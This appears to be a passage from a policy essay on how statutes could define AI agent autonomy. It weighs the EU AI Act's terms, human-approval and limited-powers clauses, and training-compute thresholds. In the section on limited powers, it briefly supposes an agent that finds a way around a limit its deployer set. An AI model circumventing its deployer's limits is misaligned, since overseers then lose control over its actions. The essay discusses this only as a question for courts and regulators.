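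Very little in the AI Act depends on the term "adaptiveness." The Act's definition of an AI system says that a system "may" exhibit adaptiveness, and the Commission takes this to mean that adaptiveness is optional. The recital defines adaptiveness as self-learning that changes a system's behavior while it is in use. This differs from OpenAI's idea of coping with the unexpected, because a model that never changes after training could still handle a surprising request well. Nannini and colleagues read the EU term more broadly, to include memory and learning within a conversation.

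What the provider foresaw does matter elsewhere in the Act, because an unplanned change can count as a "substantial modification" of the system. Nannini and colleagues consider the boundary between expected adaptation and modification a central problem for agents. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behavior drifts in ways its provider can't trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

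Like the British definition, the independent execution clause depends on a fact and does not require success. Under it, the purchasing agent's solo version clearly acts autonomously when it places a $40 order, and the approval version clearly doesn't. The clause also excludes automated reviewers, since a classifier is not an individual. Human in the loop was among the attributes on which Cihon and colleagues' raters agreed most, which is mildly encouraging.

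A court would need to know what counts as one action and what counts as approval. An employee may have approved a plan with 30 steps, or clicked "yes" without reading. Britain's drafters faced a similar problem with people who monitor a system inattentively. They dealt with it partly through the words "with a view to immediate intervention," which make the person's purpose in watching part of the test. An agent statute could require that the approver saw the action's main effects and had time to refuse. That would be better law, though a permission log would no longer be enough to prove compliance.

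The clause also treats a meeting reminder and a bank transfer alike, so a legislature would have to add language about consequences. The definition doesn't itself require anyone's approval, so Anthropic's advice against mandating particular patterns of oversight would apply to whatever duties were later attached to the term.

The clause on limited powers is the most workable of the four, because the deployer can write the list of powers before launch and an inspector can read it. The closest existing practice is the first task that Nannini and colleagues give to companies under EU law, which is to make an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons.

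The regulator would have to say how detailed the list must be, and whether a broad entry such as "may run Python code" is acceptable. A court would have to decide what "must prevent" means when the agent finds a way around a limit that the deployer set in good faith. Strict liability would push deployers toward narrower tools. A duty to take reasonable precautions would be easier on small companies, and a court applying it could ask whether the limits were in software outside the model, like Google's policy engine. Nannini and colleagues expect the EU's cybersecurity standard for AI to cover where such limits are located.

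A list of powers also doesn't measure how much autonomy an agent has, and a deployer could comply fully with a very long one. The clause would require deployers to disclose an agent's powers honestly and enforce its limits, but a legislature that wanted to cap the powers themselves would need further rules, such as a dollar limit on payments.

### The comparison with training compute

A threshold on training compute is easier to apply than any of these clauses. At the speed of the chip in Heim and Koessler's example, the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations corresponds to about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,000 chips running for under 11 weeks. A regulator can check a developer's figure against records of chips and hours, and two inspectors should reach nearly the same answer.

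Training compute is a poor measure of agency, though. Both versions of the purchasing agent use the same model, with the same training compute, so the law would treat them alike. The duty also falls on the company that trained the model, which may not know that the purchasing company has switched off approvals.

The link between compute and capability is loosening too. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years a model trained with exactly the threshold amount $C$ has capabilities that once required

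$$C \times g^{t}$$

With $g = 3$, after three years a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations would match an earlier one that had needed $2.7 \times 10^{26}$. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some evidence of how far this has gone in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that this includes the later stages of training. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

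Models trained with just under $10^{26}$ operations would remain well above the EU's threshold but fall below the $10^{26}$ threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier models. Lowering California's threshold would bring them under the law, along with many older and weaker models.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure for voluntary limits, based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems. Much of what makes a model useful as an agent probably comes from that stage, so a limit on loss could miss it.

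Regulators can still use compute as the first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, but they can't use it to determine which deployments need a person watching. A clause on independent execution or powers at least addresses properties relevant to that decision.

### Writing a rough term now, or waiting

The best argument for putting a rough term into law now is that the law on cars developed this way. British drafters wrote "an acceptably safe standard" and set up a procedure for defining it later. SAE published its levels before they were good enough, then revised them over 12 years to reach the current edition. Eley, King and colleagues (2024), in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, trace how the document changed both to reflect and to support what the industry was learning.

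A rough term for agents could develop in a similar way. The statute might say that oversight must match an agent's autonomy, and standards bodies could then define the levels and update them as products change. Outside certificates of the kind Feng and colleagues propose could show which level an agent had reached. Courts already apply words like "reasonable" and become more consistent as cases accumulate. A rule would also already be in place when the first serious accident happened.

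The case for waiting rests largely on what has happened in the EU. The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" has applied there since February 2025, but no one has yet defined levels that have legal effect. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues reported that only one of the main draft standards, on quality management, had been through public consultation. The others were still confidential working drafts, so most companies couldn't read the text that was supposed to explain their duties. The standards bodies were aiming to finish in the last quarter of the year. Research on attacks against agents came too late to be considered in the cybersecurity draft, and the nonprofit The Future Society predicted in a report that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents."

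A rough legal term can also lead companies to make worse choices before it is refined. If a legislature had equated safety with human approval in 2024, deployers would now have a legal reason to prefer manual review, which did much worse than auto mode in Anthropic's experiment. SAE's scale was easier to correct because it was voluntary. The comparison with cars is also weaker than it looks, since SAE spent those 12 years refining its description of one task that everyone already understood.

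I think the harm from a vague definition of autonomy depends on how the statute uses the term. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a company already knows that it has a high-risk system and must decide how much oversight the system needs. If the level of autonomy is unclear, the company and the regulator may argue about whether one reviewer is enough, but both know that the duty exists. Vagueness is much worse in a term that determines who the law covers. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that in November 2026 two groups of advisers to the European Commission called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, "highly autonomous" or difficult to reverse. This is sensible advice, but if a legislature made "highly autonomous" the trigger for a penalty, a company whose purchasing agent can place orders of up to $500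 would have no way to find out whether the penalty applied to it.
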